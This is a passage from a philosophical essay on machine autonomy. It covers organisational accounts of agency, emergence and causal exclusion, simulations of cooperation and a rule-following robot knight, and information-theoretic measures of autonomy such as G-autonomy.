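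His simplest example of an autonomous system is a protocell, a primitive forerunner of the living cell. It takes in food F, gives off waste W, and builds a membrane from molecules M through three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

Together, these reactions turn one unit of food into one extra unit of A, one of membrane and one of waste. The membrane holds A, B and C together so they can keep reacting, and the reactions replace membrane molecules as they decay. If B produces too few membrane molecules, the membrane fails and A, B and C disperse. Barandiaran concludes that each process has a right and a wrong rate, and that the protocell's own organisation determines which is which.

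Maintaining itself is not enough to make a system an agent. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency. The system must define itself as an individual, it must be a source of activity, and it must regulate that activity according to a norm. Parkinson's tremors originate in the person's own body but fail the third condition. A bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of sugar meets all three, since swimming this way helps keep it alive.

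The grocery robot does much worse. It moves under its own power, but people decided which parts belong to it and what it is for. A torn membrane is bad for the protocell itself, but the robot has nothing to lose, in the sense that a low battery is bad only for the shop and the waiting customer.

### Machines that depend on others

Barandiaran sets robots aside in a footnote, arguing that people must design and maintain them and that outside constraints fully determine them. He promises to return to machines at the end of the article but does not. A newborn baby also depends on other people, so dependence on others cannot be the decisive point. The relevant difference must be that the baby's body continually rebuilds itself from the milk it is given, while the robot wears out until a mechanic replaces its parts.

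Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that if a designer fully specifies what a system is, and the system cannot regenerate itself by its own actions, it can only follow the laws in its design. Learning doesn't change this, because the designer also sets the limits within which it learns. The system's goals therefore remain external to it. On this view, the grocery robot lacks autonomy in the strong sense, however well it finds its way. A language-model agent that depends on a company's computers and staff would lack it too.

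But they do not rule out artificial autonomy. A designer could create conditions in which a system forms and sustains itself, instead of specifying the finished system. The system would not have to be alive, either. They define an autonomous system as a set of processes that depend on one another, mark themselves off from everything else, and would tend to run down if separated. They think habits of behaviour and social interactions might meet this definition.

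Explaining human autonomy requires the higher levels that they allow for. A prisoner on hunger strike acts on her own reasons while damaging the biological organisation that keeps her alive. The norms of metabolism cannot explain this, but a commitment she has built up and sustained over years might. If self-maintenance at the level of commitments can make an agent's reasons its own, a machine without a metabolism might also have reasons of its own.

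Metabolism is therefore probably not necessary for autonomy in Cardoso and Pereira's sense. Constitutive autonomy is not enough either, since a bacterium has it but cannot revise any goal. The organisational view is more convincing as an explanation of how anything comes to matter to a system.

One remaining disagreement is whether programs that simulate self-maintenance are autonomous. A functionalist may hold that a simulated protocell is autonomous because it has the relevant pattern. Froese and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether anything in a computer can be autopoietic. The simulated membrane does nothing to preserve the circuits that run the program, so anyone who calls the protocell autonomous has to argue that maintaining something within the simulation is enough.

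### Whether the higher level does anything

Even an organism's organisation may seem to do no work of its own. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument raises this problem for all higher-level causes. Suppose the grocery robot's planner compares two routes and the robot turns left. Applied to this case, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
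2. The electrical states of the robot's circuits are therefore a sufficient cause of the turn.
3. The comparison of routes is something distinct from those electrical states.
4. Apart from rare coincidences, such as two bullets hitting a victim at once, events do not have two distinct sufficient causes.
5. So the comparison does not cause the turn.

The same reasoning applies to a person's decision and the activity of her neurons. If it succeeds, nobody's reasons ever cause what they do.

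Defenders of strong emergence can deny that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. That denial is hard to believe in the robot's case, because an accurate simulation of its circuits would reproduce the left turn without anything added.

The main reply from weak emergence is that the higher and lower levels are not separate causes. Bedau holds that a weakly emergent phenomenon consists of nothing more than lower-level events in a certain arrangement, and that its causal powers come from theirs. A flock can pull a straggler back into line only through the positions and velocities of the straggler's neighbours. Likewise, when a crowd blocks a street, the crowd and its members are not separate causes of the blockage. The comparison of routes causes the turn because, on this occasion, it consists of those electrical states.

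This keeps the higher-level cause but gives up any claim that it adds a new force. Cardoso and Pereira's argument doesn't need that claim. They compare the brain to a computer whose software controls the hardware, and they explain that each instruction exists in memory as a physical pattern. One part of the machine's physical state is therefore controlling another, without a higher level overruling physics.

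Barandiaran compares an agent's organisation to a flour sieve. To explain why only fine particles lie under the sieve, it is more useful to know the size of the holes than the path of every particle. In an organism, he adds, the sieve and the flour belong to the same system, because the organisation selects among the movements of its own parts.

The sieve comparison shows that a good explanation may have to mention structure. It does not show that structure has causal power beyond that of the matter arranged in it, since the sieve stops a lump of flour by ordinary physical contact. Barandiaran grants that the organisation is no different from all the constituents together with all their relations. Autonomy does not require any such extra power. If the robot would have turned right had the scores been reversed, its comparison of the scores explains the turn, whatever its circuits are made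 of.

### Unforeseen behaviour and self-generated behaviour

A software crash is unforeseen, but it does not make a machine more autonomous. So we need another way to tell whether a machine's unplanned behaviour is its own.

Two other surprises are less simple. One robot's software has rules against crowds and long detours. Outside a school, these rules interact so that the robot shuttles between two corners until its battery runs out. Another robot learns from its delivery times to wait near a bakery until the crowd outside the same school has thinned. The engineers foresaw neither behaviour. Both come from interactions between the robot's parts and its surroundings, and deriving either may require a simulation.

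A stricter definition of emergence does not separate the two cases. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that a weakly emergent state must not only meet Bedau's condition but also be algorithmically compressible, which means roughly that a description much shorter than a full list of details can capture it. This excludes a patternless jumble that someone could derive only by simulation. But "it went back and forth until the battery died" is a short description of a malfunction, so malfunctions can also be emergent in this stricter sense.

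Barandiaran takes a better test from the philosopher Denis Walsh. If a goal-directed system's circumstances change but its goal stays the same, its means change to suit the new circumstances. Suppose roadworks close the pavement by the bakery. If the second robot finds another place to wait, or another street, and still delivers on time, the waiting served a goal that guides its behaviour. If roadworks close one of the first robot's two corners, the shuttling stops. The robot doesn't look for another way to shuttle, and the shuttling was a failure all along by its own scoring of routes.

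Whether a behaviour is a system's own thus depends much more on why it occurs than on who expected it. The judge's refusals are her own even though everyone expects them. Boden points out that people cannot always predict their own choices and may have to go through the choosing to find out what they will do.

The second robot only partly passes Walsh's test. Waiting by the bakery is its own solution, because the robot found this method and would drop it if it stopped working. But the engineers supplied the goal of fast delivery, which the robot cannot revise, and emergence would not make that goal its own.

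It also matters which system an emergent property belongs to. When a flock of Boids divides around a pillar, only the flock as a whole divides. If delivery robots from several shops gradually came to keep left on a narrow pavement, a convention would have emerged among them, but each robot might still be following a fixed rule for avoiding collisions. The emergence of a norm in a population of programs therefore does not show that any one of them is autonomous.

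## Two computer models offered as evidence

Cardoso and Pereira base their case on the simulated populations and the robot knight, programs that Pereira had already built with other colleagues. Pereira and Saptawijaya call these two areas of research the collective and individual realms in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*. The programs work as designed, but it is less clear that they are evidence about autonomy.

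### The cooperation game

The population model uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish. Suppose delivery robots from two shops meet every morning, and each can carry a parcel for the other. Carrying a parcel costs a robot 1 point and saves the other robot 2. A robot that carries the parcel cooperates, and a robot that refuses defects. The table gives the points that one robot earns:

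| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This robot cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **This robot defects** | 2 | 0 |

Each robot earns an extra point by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting is therefore the better choice if they meet only once, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Repeated meetings change the problem because each robot can respond to how the other has behaved.

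In 2011, Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, studied repeated games that last ten rounds on average. They also added noise, a small chance that a player makes the opposite move to the one it intended. Each player follows one of five strategies:

- **Always cooperate.**
- **Always defect.**
- **Tit-for-tat:** cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's last move.
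- **Win-stay-lose-shift:** repeat the last move if it went well, and otherwise change it.
- **Intention recognition:** estimate whether the other player is cooperative, and act accordingly.

Tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, but it performs badly when there is noise. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they can keep taking turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern.

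### How players infer intentions

An intention recogniser keeps a record of its last few rounds with each partner. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probable influences between them. Here, a partner's trust in the recogniser influences the partner's intention, which influences the partner's moves. The recogniser estimates this trust from how often it has cooperated, then infers the more probable intention from the partner's moves.

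The calculation reduces to a short rule. Let *P* be the number of remembered rounds in which the recogniser cooperated minus the number in which it defected, and let *Q* be the same figure for its partner. The recogniser cooperates if

*sP* + *Q* ≥ 0,

where *s* is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how strongly it expects trust to lead to cooperation. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and the recogniser remembers two rounds, in both of which it cooperated. If its partner cooperated once and defected once, the sum is 0.4 and the recogniser cooperates. If its partner defected twice, the sum is −1.6 and it defects. It can therefore forgive a single slip that would make tit-for-tat retaliate.

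Han and colleagues use "intention" here to mean only a player's character or type, which is how cooperative the player generally is towards the recogniser. The recogniser doesn't work out what its partner is planning or why.

### How strategies spread

Successful strategies spread by imitation. The program picks two players at random, *i* and *j*, and compares their average payoffs, *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ. Player *i* then adopts *j*'s strategy with probability

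1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵢ))).

The number β determines how much success matters. If *j* earns one point more per round, *i* copies it with a probability of about 73 per cent when β is 1, but only about 52 per cent when β is 0.1. Players also switch at random to another strategy on the list, but so rarely that the whole population usually settles on one strategy before the next switch. The researchers therefore calculated the share of time the population spends on each strategy.

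The first populations had 100 players, who could always cooperate, always defect, or follow one additional strategy. The recognisers remembered only two rounds. In the low-noise case, players made 1 per cent of their moves by mistake, the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, and β was 0.1. In the high-noise case, players made 10 per cent of their moves by mistake, the benefit was three times the cost, and β was 1.

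| Additional strategy | Low noise: time on this strategy | Low noise: time on always defect | High noise: time on this strategy | High noise: time on always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention recognition | 68% | 25% | 91% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 54% | 40% | 10% | 86% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 4% | 95% | 0% | 100% |

When intention recognition replaces tit-for-tat, the population spends 75 rather than 60 per cent of its time away from universal defection in the low-noise case, and 93 rather than 14 per cent in the high-noise case. These figures don't measure how often players cooperate, since even recognisers sometimes defect against one another. The two cases also differ in three respects, so noise alone may not explain the larger gap in the high-noise case. But the recognisers' advantage depends on noise, because without it they behave just like tit-for-tat players in these populations.

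Longer memories help the recognisers further by making them less likely to defect against one another and against unconditional cooperators, and less likely to cooperate with players who always defect. When all five strategies were available, the population still used intention recognition most of the time.

### Cooperation with an unpleasant side

*The Role of Intention Recognition in The Evolution of Cooperative Behavior*, by Han, Pereira and Santos, reports a similar result with a recogniser that learns from a library of recorded games instead of using a Bayesian network. The recogniser classifies its partner as following one of the other four strategies and chooses the move that earned the most against that strategy in the library. In tests with 5 per cent noise, it classified its partner correctly about 82 per cent of the time.

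The simulated populations started with equal numbers of recognisers, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Recognisers sometimes took over once the benefit of cooperation was about 1.2 times its cost, and always did from about 1.4 times. When tit-for-tat players replaced them, the figures were 1.4 and 2.1. The researchers also ran a contest between six strategies in which unconditional defectors started with twice as many players as any other group. The recognisers always won, but the defectors won when the researchers left the recognisers out.

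However, these recognisers exploit anyone who always cooperates. In a ten-round game without noise, a recogniser cooperates with such a partner twice and then defects eight times. With the payoffs in the parcel example, it earns 18 points while its partner loses 6, although each could have earned 10 by cooperating throughout. This exploitation helps keep the population stable, because unconditional cooperators would otherwise become more common and defectors could easily exploit them.

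The simulations are good evidence that, under these rules, a simple ability to judge partners by their records can make cooperation much more stable. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that the abilities to make commitments and to apologise also promote cooperation. But cooperation here is a pattern of moves and payoffs, and a strategy that promotes it may treat some players in ways most people would consider unfair.

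### Whether the players are autonomous

Cardoso and Pereira credit the players with "some degree of autonomy" and link the strategies that become stable to "emergent norms". On Boden's dimensions, a recogniser with a short memory is perhaps medium on inner history, because its next move depends on earlier rounds. It is low on self-generation, because programmers wrote its strategy and fixed the payoffs. It is also low on reflective revision, because it can't evaluate whether earning points is worthwhile or whether it should exploit a generous partner.

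A player that imitates can replace its whole strategy, but this doesn't raise the score for revision, because a formula makes the replacement and the new strategy always comes from the programmers' list. Han and colleagues also point out that the same process can be interpreted as reproduction, in which successful players have more offspring and the offspring inherit their strategies. On that interpretation, no individual ever changes its strategy. The mathematics is the same either way, so the results cannot be evidence that individual players revise anything.

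The population as a whole does change, and what it does next depends on its past, so it might score higher than its members on inner history. But selection involves no reflection on the strategies it favours, and it is limited to those that the researchers supplied. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, Pereira describes the agents in this kind of research as "in effect sets of strategies defined by rules".

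The experiment tests which strategies survive, not whether the players are autonomous. If unconditional defectors had beaten the recognisers, the recognisers would have been less successful but just as autonomous, because they would have had the same memories and made the same calculations. Any claim about the players' autonomy has to come from examining how they work, which someone could do without running the simulation.

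### The robot knight

The knight is a better candidate, because he compares possible futures before he acts. Lopes and Pereira created him in *Prospective Storytelling Agents* for interactive stories in an animated three-dimensional world. A wizard has imprisoned a princess in a castle across a river. Two bridges cross the river, and in the main version of the story a human guards one and a giant spider guards the other.

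The program finds plans by abduction, which means reasoning from a result to assumptions that would produce it. A doctor uses abduction when she sees a rash and infers that the patient may have measles. She is explaining something that has already happened, whereas the knight reasons from something he is trying to bring about to actions that would achieve it. His program goes through four steps:

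1. It reasons backwards from the rescue and finds three options, which are to fight the human, to fight the spider, or to stay on his side of the river and give up the rescue.
2. It reasons forwards from each option to its consequences. These include the knight's chance of survival, which depends on stored estimates of how likely he is to defeat each kind of guard.
3. It rejects options that violate a constraint, such as a minimum chance of survival.
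4. It uses preferences to choose among the remaining options. It favours those that achieve more goals and, other things being equal, those with better odds of survival.

A constraint rules out an option, while a preference only ranks it against others. A diner's nut allergy is a constraint against the walnut salad, however good it is, while liking soup more than melon is a preference.

Suppose the knight has a 70 per cent chance of surviving a fight with the human and a 40 per cent chance against the spider, and the minimum acceptable chance is 60 per cent. He fights and kills the human. The princess is angry that he has killed a man, so the story starts again with a new rule against killing humans. The knight now has no acceptable way across the river, so he gives up. The princess is angry again and tells him he must attempt the rescue whatever the risk. He fights the spider and dies.

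| Option | No added rules | Rule against killing humans | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight the human | Chosen | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fight the spider | Too dangerous | Too dangerous | Chosen |
| Stay behind | Fails to save her | Chosen | Forbidden |

Cardoso and Pereira are inconsistent about which guard is stronger. When they explain why the knight first kills the human, they call the spider "easier to kill", but soon afterwards they call it "undefeatable". In the original paper, Lopes and Pereira report that the knight chooses the human guard because this gives him a better chance of survival. The spider must therefore be the stronger guard, and "easier to kill" is evidently a slip.

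Cardoso and Pereira think the knight's death illustrates how moral success depends on luck. But they also say the spider kills him because his chance of survival is below the minimum. If the program turns any chance below the minimum into certain death, luck plays little part in his death. The knight dies because a rule sends him into a fight he has already calculated he should avoid.

### Whose rules the knight follows

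The knight makes decisions in the thin sense. His autonomy rates medium on inner history and reflective revision but low on self-generation. The model does show that a program can combine foresight, fixed prohibitions and preferences, and that adding a single rule can change its decision in an intelligible way.

Cardoso and Pereira see in this "a rudimentary sort of reflective equilibrium". The term usually means adjusting one's moral principles and one's judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. For example, someone who believes that lying is always wrong may revise that principle after considering a case in which a lie saves a life. The knight makes only half of this adjustment, because he changes his plan to fit the rules but never revises a rule when it leads to a terrible plan.

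The knight's new rules don't come from his own reflection either. In *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe moral updating as happening when, for instance, an authority imposes other rules. They also describe a later updating method, which Cardoso and Pereira cite in their account of the knight. It gives each rule a name that the program can use to turn the rule on or off, but the programmers must supply all the rules at the start. With this method, the princess would only be switching on a rule that the programmers had already written for him.

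When the robot gives up the rescue, he is obeying the princess's rule against killing humans and the programmers' rule about survival, though he may seem to show some independence. When she adds the rule about rescue, he doesn't object that she has no right to demand his life. A human knight might make the same sacrifice, and his choice could be autonomous if he had considered refusing and decided that her life was worth the risk. The robot's program has no step for considering refusal.

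In another version of the story, Lopes and Pereira put human guards on both bridges, so the knight must break either the rule against killing humans or the rule that he must save princesses. By default, the program chooses the plan that violates the fewest constraints and achieves the most goals. Killing a guard and leaving the princess in the castle each violate one constraint, but only killing a guard achieves the goal of rescuing her, so the knight kills one.

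The program gave each rule equal weight, and the programmers' instruction about goals broke the tie, so the robot did not judge that the princess's freedom matters more than the guard's life. Lopes and Pereira mention other ways of resolving such conflicts, including rules that give one constraint priority over another. The robot can also ask the user for moral advice when it faces a dilemma. This could improve its decisions, but it would again get its standard from someone else.

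This objection does not require the knight to have free will. A deterministic program could compare a new rule with its other goals and with the results of following similar rules, and reject the rule if it did badly.

### Why build such simple models?

Cardoso and Pereira anticipate much of this criticism. They place both models near the bottom of the slope, and they acknowledge that the agents' roles and worlds are static compared with ours and that empirical evidence is not the first aim of their modelling. Pointing out that the knight is a poor example of an autonomous agent therefore doesn't refute them.

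A more serious difficulty is that the models cannot establish that the slope is the right way to think about autonomy. Someone who accepts Cardoso and Pereira's definition will say that the knight has a little autonomy, while someone who thinks autonomy requires the ability to reject a rule will say he has none. They can agree about every line of his code, so examining the code cannot settle which definition to adopt.

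Cardoso and Pereira's best defence is that building models exposes problems that philosophers miss when they only think about a concept. They admit that modellers' assumptions influence the results, and so recommend developing models and theories together. The population simulations support this defence, because few people would guess without running them that exploiting generous players could help cooperation to survive. The knight supports it less well, since his stories are simple enough to work out on paper. But programming him forced his designers to specify where a new moral rule comes from and what happens when two rules conflict. "Acting on reasons taken as one's own" can sound clear until someone has to program how an agent takes a reason as its own. The knight's program treats being told a rule as taking it as his own.

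Saptawijaya and Pereira hope to improve on this by putting agents with richer reasoning into simulated populations, where they would choose their own rules of behaviour instead of acting "from a predetermined set". A similar change to the knight would make his story more informative. Suppose the princess ordered him to kill every villager on the road to the castle, and he refused because he had worked out that the order would defeat the purpose of her earlier rule against killing. His refusal would be some evidence that he could assess a rule, unless his programmers had simply written in a ban on killing villagers.

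## Attempts to measure autonomy

Two people who read the same program can disagree about how much autonomy it has. Since about 2007, a few researchers have tried to avoid such disputes by calculating autonomy from a record of what a system and its surroundings did over time.

A measure of autonomy should give a low value to both a weathervane and a robot that tosses a coin at every corner. The wind determines where the weathervane points, and the robot ignores its surroundings and turns at random, so neither governs itself. An autonomous system should therefore be one whose own past helps to predict what it will do next, even for an observer who already knows the history of its surroundings.

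### G-autonomy

The neuroscientist Anil Seth turned this idea into a formula in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (2007) by adapting Granger causality, a statistical method from econometrics. Rainfall "Granger-causes" a river's level if past rainfall improves forecasts of the level beyond what past levels alone allow. Seth's measure, G-autonomy, is how much a system's own past improves forecasts of the system beyond what the environment's past alone allows.

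Let *x*(*t*) be a robot's speed at time *t* and *e*(*t*) the slope of the pavement. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the speed from past slopes alone, and find the variance of its errors, V_alone.
2. Fit a model that predicts the speed from past slopes and past speeds together, and find the variance of its errors, V_full.
3. Calculate ln(V_alone / V_full).

If past speeds add nothing, the two variances are equal and the result is ln(1), which is 0.

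Three simple systems show how this works. Each receives random noise with a variance of 1 at every step.

- ***x*(*t*) = 0.8*x*(*t*−1) + noise.** The environment's past is no help, so V_alone is the whole variance of *x*, which is 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.78. Once the model includes the system's past, only the new noise is unpredictable, so V_full is 1. G-autonomy is ln(2.78), or about 1.02.
- ***x*(*t*) = 0.8*e*(*t*−1) + noise, where *e* is unpredictable.** The environment's past predicts everything except the new noise, and the system's past adds nothing. Both variances are 1, so G-autonomy is 0.
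- ***x*(*t*) = noise.** Nothing helps to predict *x*. Both variances are again 1, and G-autonomy is 0.

The weathervane and the coin-tosser therefore both have low G-autonomy. But a system can score high just because its variable changes slowly. If a number *a* replaces 0.8 in the first system, its G-autonomy is −ln(1 − *a*²), which is 0.29 when *a* is 0.5 and 3.92 when *a* is 0.99. This system carries forward only earlier noise, so its score reflects how slowly random shocks fade and would be the same if nothing were steering it.

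The score also does not fall when the environment has more influence. Suppose we add the term *e*(*t*−1) to the first system, where *e* is unpredictable and has variance 1. G-autonomy is still 1.02 if the models include the environment's whole history, but it rises to 1.52 if they include only its latest value. It rises only because the system's past now provides information about earlier values of the environment that the models omit.

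A real robot has a position and a battery level as well as a speed. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, extended the method to groups of variables by comparing the volumes that the two models' errors occupy. An advantage over adding up the separate variances is that the result doesn't change if someone records the robot's position in centimetres instead of metres.

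Real data also require statistical precautions. Extra predictors usually reduce a model's errors slightly even when they are irrelevant, so researchers have to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Variables that drift over time can also produce spurious links. *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (2025) uses Granger tests to look for signs of autonomy, so it checks for drift and, where necessary, analyses the changes from one step to the next.

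### Predators, prey and flocks

In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, Seth (2010) applied G-autonomy to a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it. This fits the intuition that a well-adapted animal depends less on its immediate surroundings. However, the result is a weak test of G-autonomy because there was no independent measure of the creatures' autonomy to compare it with. A creature that keeps turning the same way for several steps is easier to predict from its own past than one that moves erratically, so the increase might mean only that evolution favoured steadier movement.

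The same article uses Granger causality to measure emergence. A property of a whole has high "G-emergence" if it depends on the parts but is autonomous from them, in the sense that its own past helps to predict it. Seth applied the measure to a simulated flock, treating the birds as the parts and the flock's centre of mass as the property of the whole. The centre of mass also helped to predict the movements of individual birds, which he interpreted as downward causation, the influence of a whole on its parts.

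*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of such measures, objects that Granger causality is not strictly causation and that its results depend on the choice of regression method. For example, a falling barometer helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) applies a later criterion for emergence to random walkers, which are points that take steps at random, and finds that their centre of mass meets it. The paper concludes that meeting the criterion need not involve any higher-level mechanism, and that a larger value does not by itself mean more emergence or more autonomy.

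### Counting autonomy in bits

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, made what they called a "tentative proposal" for a measure based on information instead of regression. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the uncertainty about a fair coin toss is one bit. Their measure is the information that a system's present state gives about its next state once an observer knows the environment's history:

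*H*(next state, given the environment's history) − *H*(next state, given the environment's history and the present state),

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains.

For normally distributed data, this is G-autonomy on a different scale. Barrett and colleagues explain that Granger causality is then exactly twice the corresponding amount of information, so the system with a G-autonomy of 1.02 scores 0.51 in natural units, or 0.74 bits.

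The information measure also gives zero to a switch that copies an unpredictable signal and to one that changes at random. But a switch that starts in a random position and then flips at every step scores one bit, the maximum for any system with two states. Knowing only the environment's history leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the switch will be on or off next, and also knowing its present position removes that uncertainty. The switch gets the maximum score even though it has no goals and no alternative to flipping.

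### When the system and its environment influence each other

Bertschinger and colleagues recognised a different problem. Their measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment, but it can fail when the system does. Suppose the flipping switch controls a lamp that shows the switch's position one step late. An observer who sees the lamp can now predict the switch's next position without looking at the switch, so the measure falls from one bit to zero, although the switch works as before. For a system that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the environment's history and calculating only how much the system's present state reveals about its next one.

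Each version goes wrong in some cases, as these six switches show:

| Switch | Bits, given the environment's history | Bits, ignoring the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies an unpredictable signal | 0 | 0 |
| Changes at random | 0 | 0 |
| Flips every step | 1 | 1 |
| Flips every step and controls a lamp | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a signal that alternates between on and off | 0 | 1 |
| Flips only when an unpredictable signal is on | 1 | 0 |

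A switch that controls a lamp and a switch that copies an alternating signal produce identical records. In both cases, the switch alternates between on and off, and the lamp or signal is always in the opposite state. The switch drives the lamp in the first case and the signal drives the switch in the second, but no calculation from the record alone can distinguish the two.

An experiment can show whether a signal controls a switch. If someone holds the signal on and the switch stops flipping, the signal was in control. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of their measure for cases in which researchers know how the system and its environment interact. The causal version still does not settle the case of the switch that flips only when a signal is on. That switch's next position depends on both its present position and the signal, and neither alone gives any information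 about the next position, so there is no principled way to credit the result to one of them.

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, divide the information about an agent's next state into four parts:

- information available only from the agent's present state;
- information available only from the environment;
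- information available from either;
- information available only from both together.

Both versions count the information that comes only from the agent. The version that takes account of the environment adds the information that requires both the agent and the environment, while the version that ignores the environment adds the information that either would provide alone. This explains the table. The ordinary flipping switch's one bit comes only from the switch, so it counts in both versions. When the switch controls a lamp, either source provides the bit, so it counts only when we ignore the environment.

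Ingel and colleagues used this division to study agents that learned by trial and error to earn rewards. One environment was a grid of 25 squares where food appeared in the corners. In the other, the agent had to memorise a repeating sequence of actions. Some of the four parts correlated strongly with the agents' rewards and with their behaviour when the researchers disturbed their observations. An engineer could use such results to estimate whether a robot relies more on its memory or its camera. There is still no agreed formula for dividing the information, and Ingel and colleagues used two.

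### Ninety-seven automata

Measures of autonomy may disagree even when researchers know exactly how a system works. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Larissa Albantakis (2021) compared more than a dozen measures related to autonomy, including those of Bertschinger and colleagues but not G-autonomy. She applied them to simulated agents whose evolved neural networks had at most four hidden units between sensors and motors.

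The agents had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. Albantakis evolved them under three conditions. In the easiest, each of two symbols always meant the same turn. In the second, the meanings of the two symbols varied at random between trials, so agents did better if they worked out the meanings and remembered them. The hardest condition had four possible symbols, also with varying meanings. She ran the evolution 50 times under each condition and took one agent from the end of each run. All 50 agents from the easiest condition completed every path, as did 31 of those with two varying symbols and 16 of those with four. This left 97 successful agents to compare.

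Because these agents all succeeded with different networks, Albantakis could separate measures that reflect the task from measures that reflect how an agent performs it. The information measure reflected the task. It was close to zero in the easiest condition and about one bit in the other two, and it varied little between agents in the same condition. With two varying symbols, the bit was probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant left. The causal version, which Albantakis calculated by setting the units to every possible state, differed substantially between agents that had evolved for the same task.

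Some measures agreed closely, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Information ignoring the environment, and the variety of states the agent passes through | 0.99 |
| Information ignoring the environment, and information given the sensors' history | 0.85 |
| Information given the sensors' history, and its causal version | 0.70 |

The correlation of 0.99 is not reassuring, because these agents contained no randomness and could therefore score higher on the version that ignores the environment simply by passing through a greater variety of states.

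Another measure, the share of the direct causes of an agent's movements that lay in its hidden units, did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Albantakis also calculated Φ ("phi"), a quantity from integrated information theory, which is a theory of consciousness. Φ measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a single whole, and it is always zero for a network in which signals travel only forwards. One agent from the easiest condition had a Φ of zero and a low score on the causal information measure, but its hidden units still contributed heavily to its movements, so, as with autonomy profiles, there is no single answer to how autonomous it is.

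Albantakis concludes that causal measures are preferable when researchers know a system's mechanisms, and that two systems with the same behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. This conflicts with any test based only on a machine's answers, such as Turing's imitation game. Her results show that very different networks can perform similarly, but the correlations cannot establish that those networks differ in autonomy.

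### Choosing what to record

Measuring a robot's autonomy on a street also requires deciding which facts to record and how often. *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems* (Bown and Martin, 2012) compares two records of a journey in a driverless car. In a second-by-second record, the car's past predicts its speed better than the passenger's behavior does, since the passenger is on the phone. Over an afternoon, the addresses the passenger enters predict where the car will be, and the car no longer seems autonomous. Both results are correct because they concern different matters, just as the delivery robot is autonomous about its turns but not about the address.

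Bown and Martin also consider a tape player, whose sound seems highly autonomous because a musician playing along has almost no effect on it. They suggest two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to take into account which tape is in the machine, whether it is playing and how loud it is, all of which depend on the operator. The other is to deny autonomy to anything completely predictable, which would also exclude the flipping switch. But a long and varied tape can be hard to predict until someone has heard it several times, and a thoughtful person can be very predictable.

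Bertschinger and colleagues suggested a more demanding condition for systems that adapt. An observer who knows what is best for such a system might predict its behaviour from its environment alone, so they required the system to be "capable of pursuing different objectives in the same environment". This condition is closer to what people mean by autonomy, but the observer must also identify the system's objectives, which requires more than a sequence of its states.

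### What the measures reach

Of Boden's three dimensions, these measures mainly capture inner history, or how much a system's past affects how it responds. Bertschinger's research report for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences (2009) describes the information measure as closely related to memory. But the measure can give memory too little weight. If the observer's record goes back far enough, it may include the events that the system remembers, and the system's memory then adds nothing to its measured autonomy. Albantakis warns that with a long enough record, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. She argues that memory should count towards autonomy in some way, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

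The measures do not capture self-generation, because they would all assign the same value to an evolved controller and a hand-written copy of it, even under experimental intervention.

These measures do not detect reflective revision either, partly because they usually describe a system whose rules stay the same. Ingel and colleagues stopped the learning process whenever they analysed an agent, and Albantakis's networks could not change during an agent's life. Repeating the calculation before and after a change, as Ingel and colleagues did during training, would show only that the system's dynamics had changed. It would not show whether the system had examined its old rules and found them inadequate, or whether an engineer had installed new ones.

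The measures also can't show whether an agent acts for reasons, because they depend on how states follow one another and not on what those states represent. If the record contains only "accept" and "refuse", the judge who always refuses bribes scores zero, because there is no uncertainty about her decisions for her past to remove. The flipping switch gets the maximum score. A richer record of the judge's brain activity might raise her score, but a similar record might also raise the score of someone who refuses bribes out of unthinking habit.

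Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, lists conditions for agency and free will that include having viable alternatives and being unconstrained in taking at least two of them. The switch meets two of his other conditions, since it is a definite thing and has a non-random inner process, but it has no alternatives. A record of a system's actions does not include the options it considered and rejected.

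In the preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2025) try to measure how much "coercion" an environment imposes on a system at each step, and illustrate the idea with the Game of Life. They use "coercion" to mean causal influence, so it covers a gust of wind as well as a threat. A system is self-determining, in their sense, if it influences its own next state more than the environment does. They intend self-determination as a non-mental concept and consider it necessary but not sufficient for agency.

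Such a measure also could not distinguish the threat against the pharmacist from a friend's advice not to call the police. In both cases, somebody speaks to her and she does not call, and an experiment might show that she would have called if nobody had spoken.

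## From autonomy to moral agency

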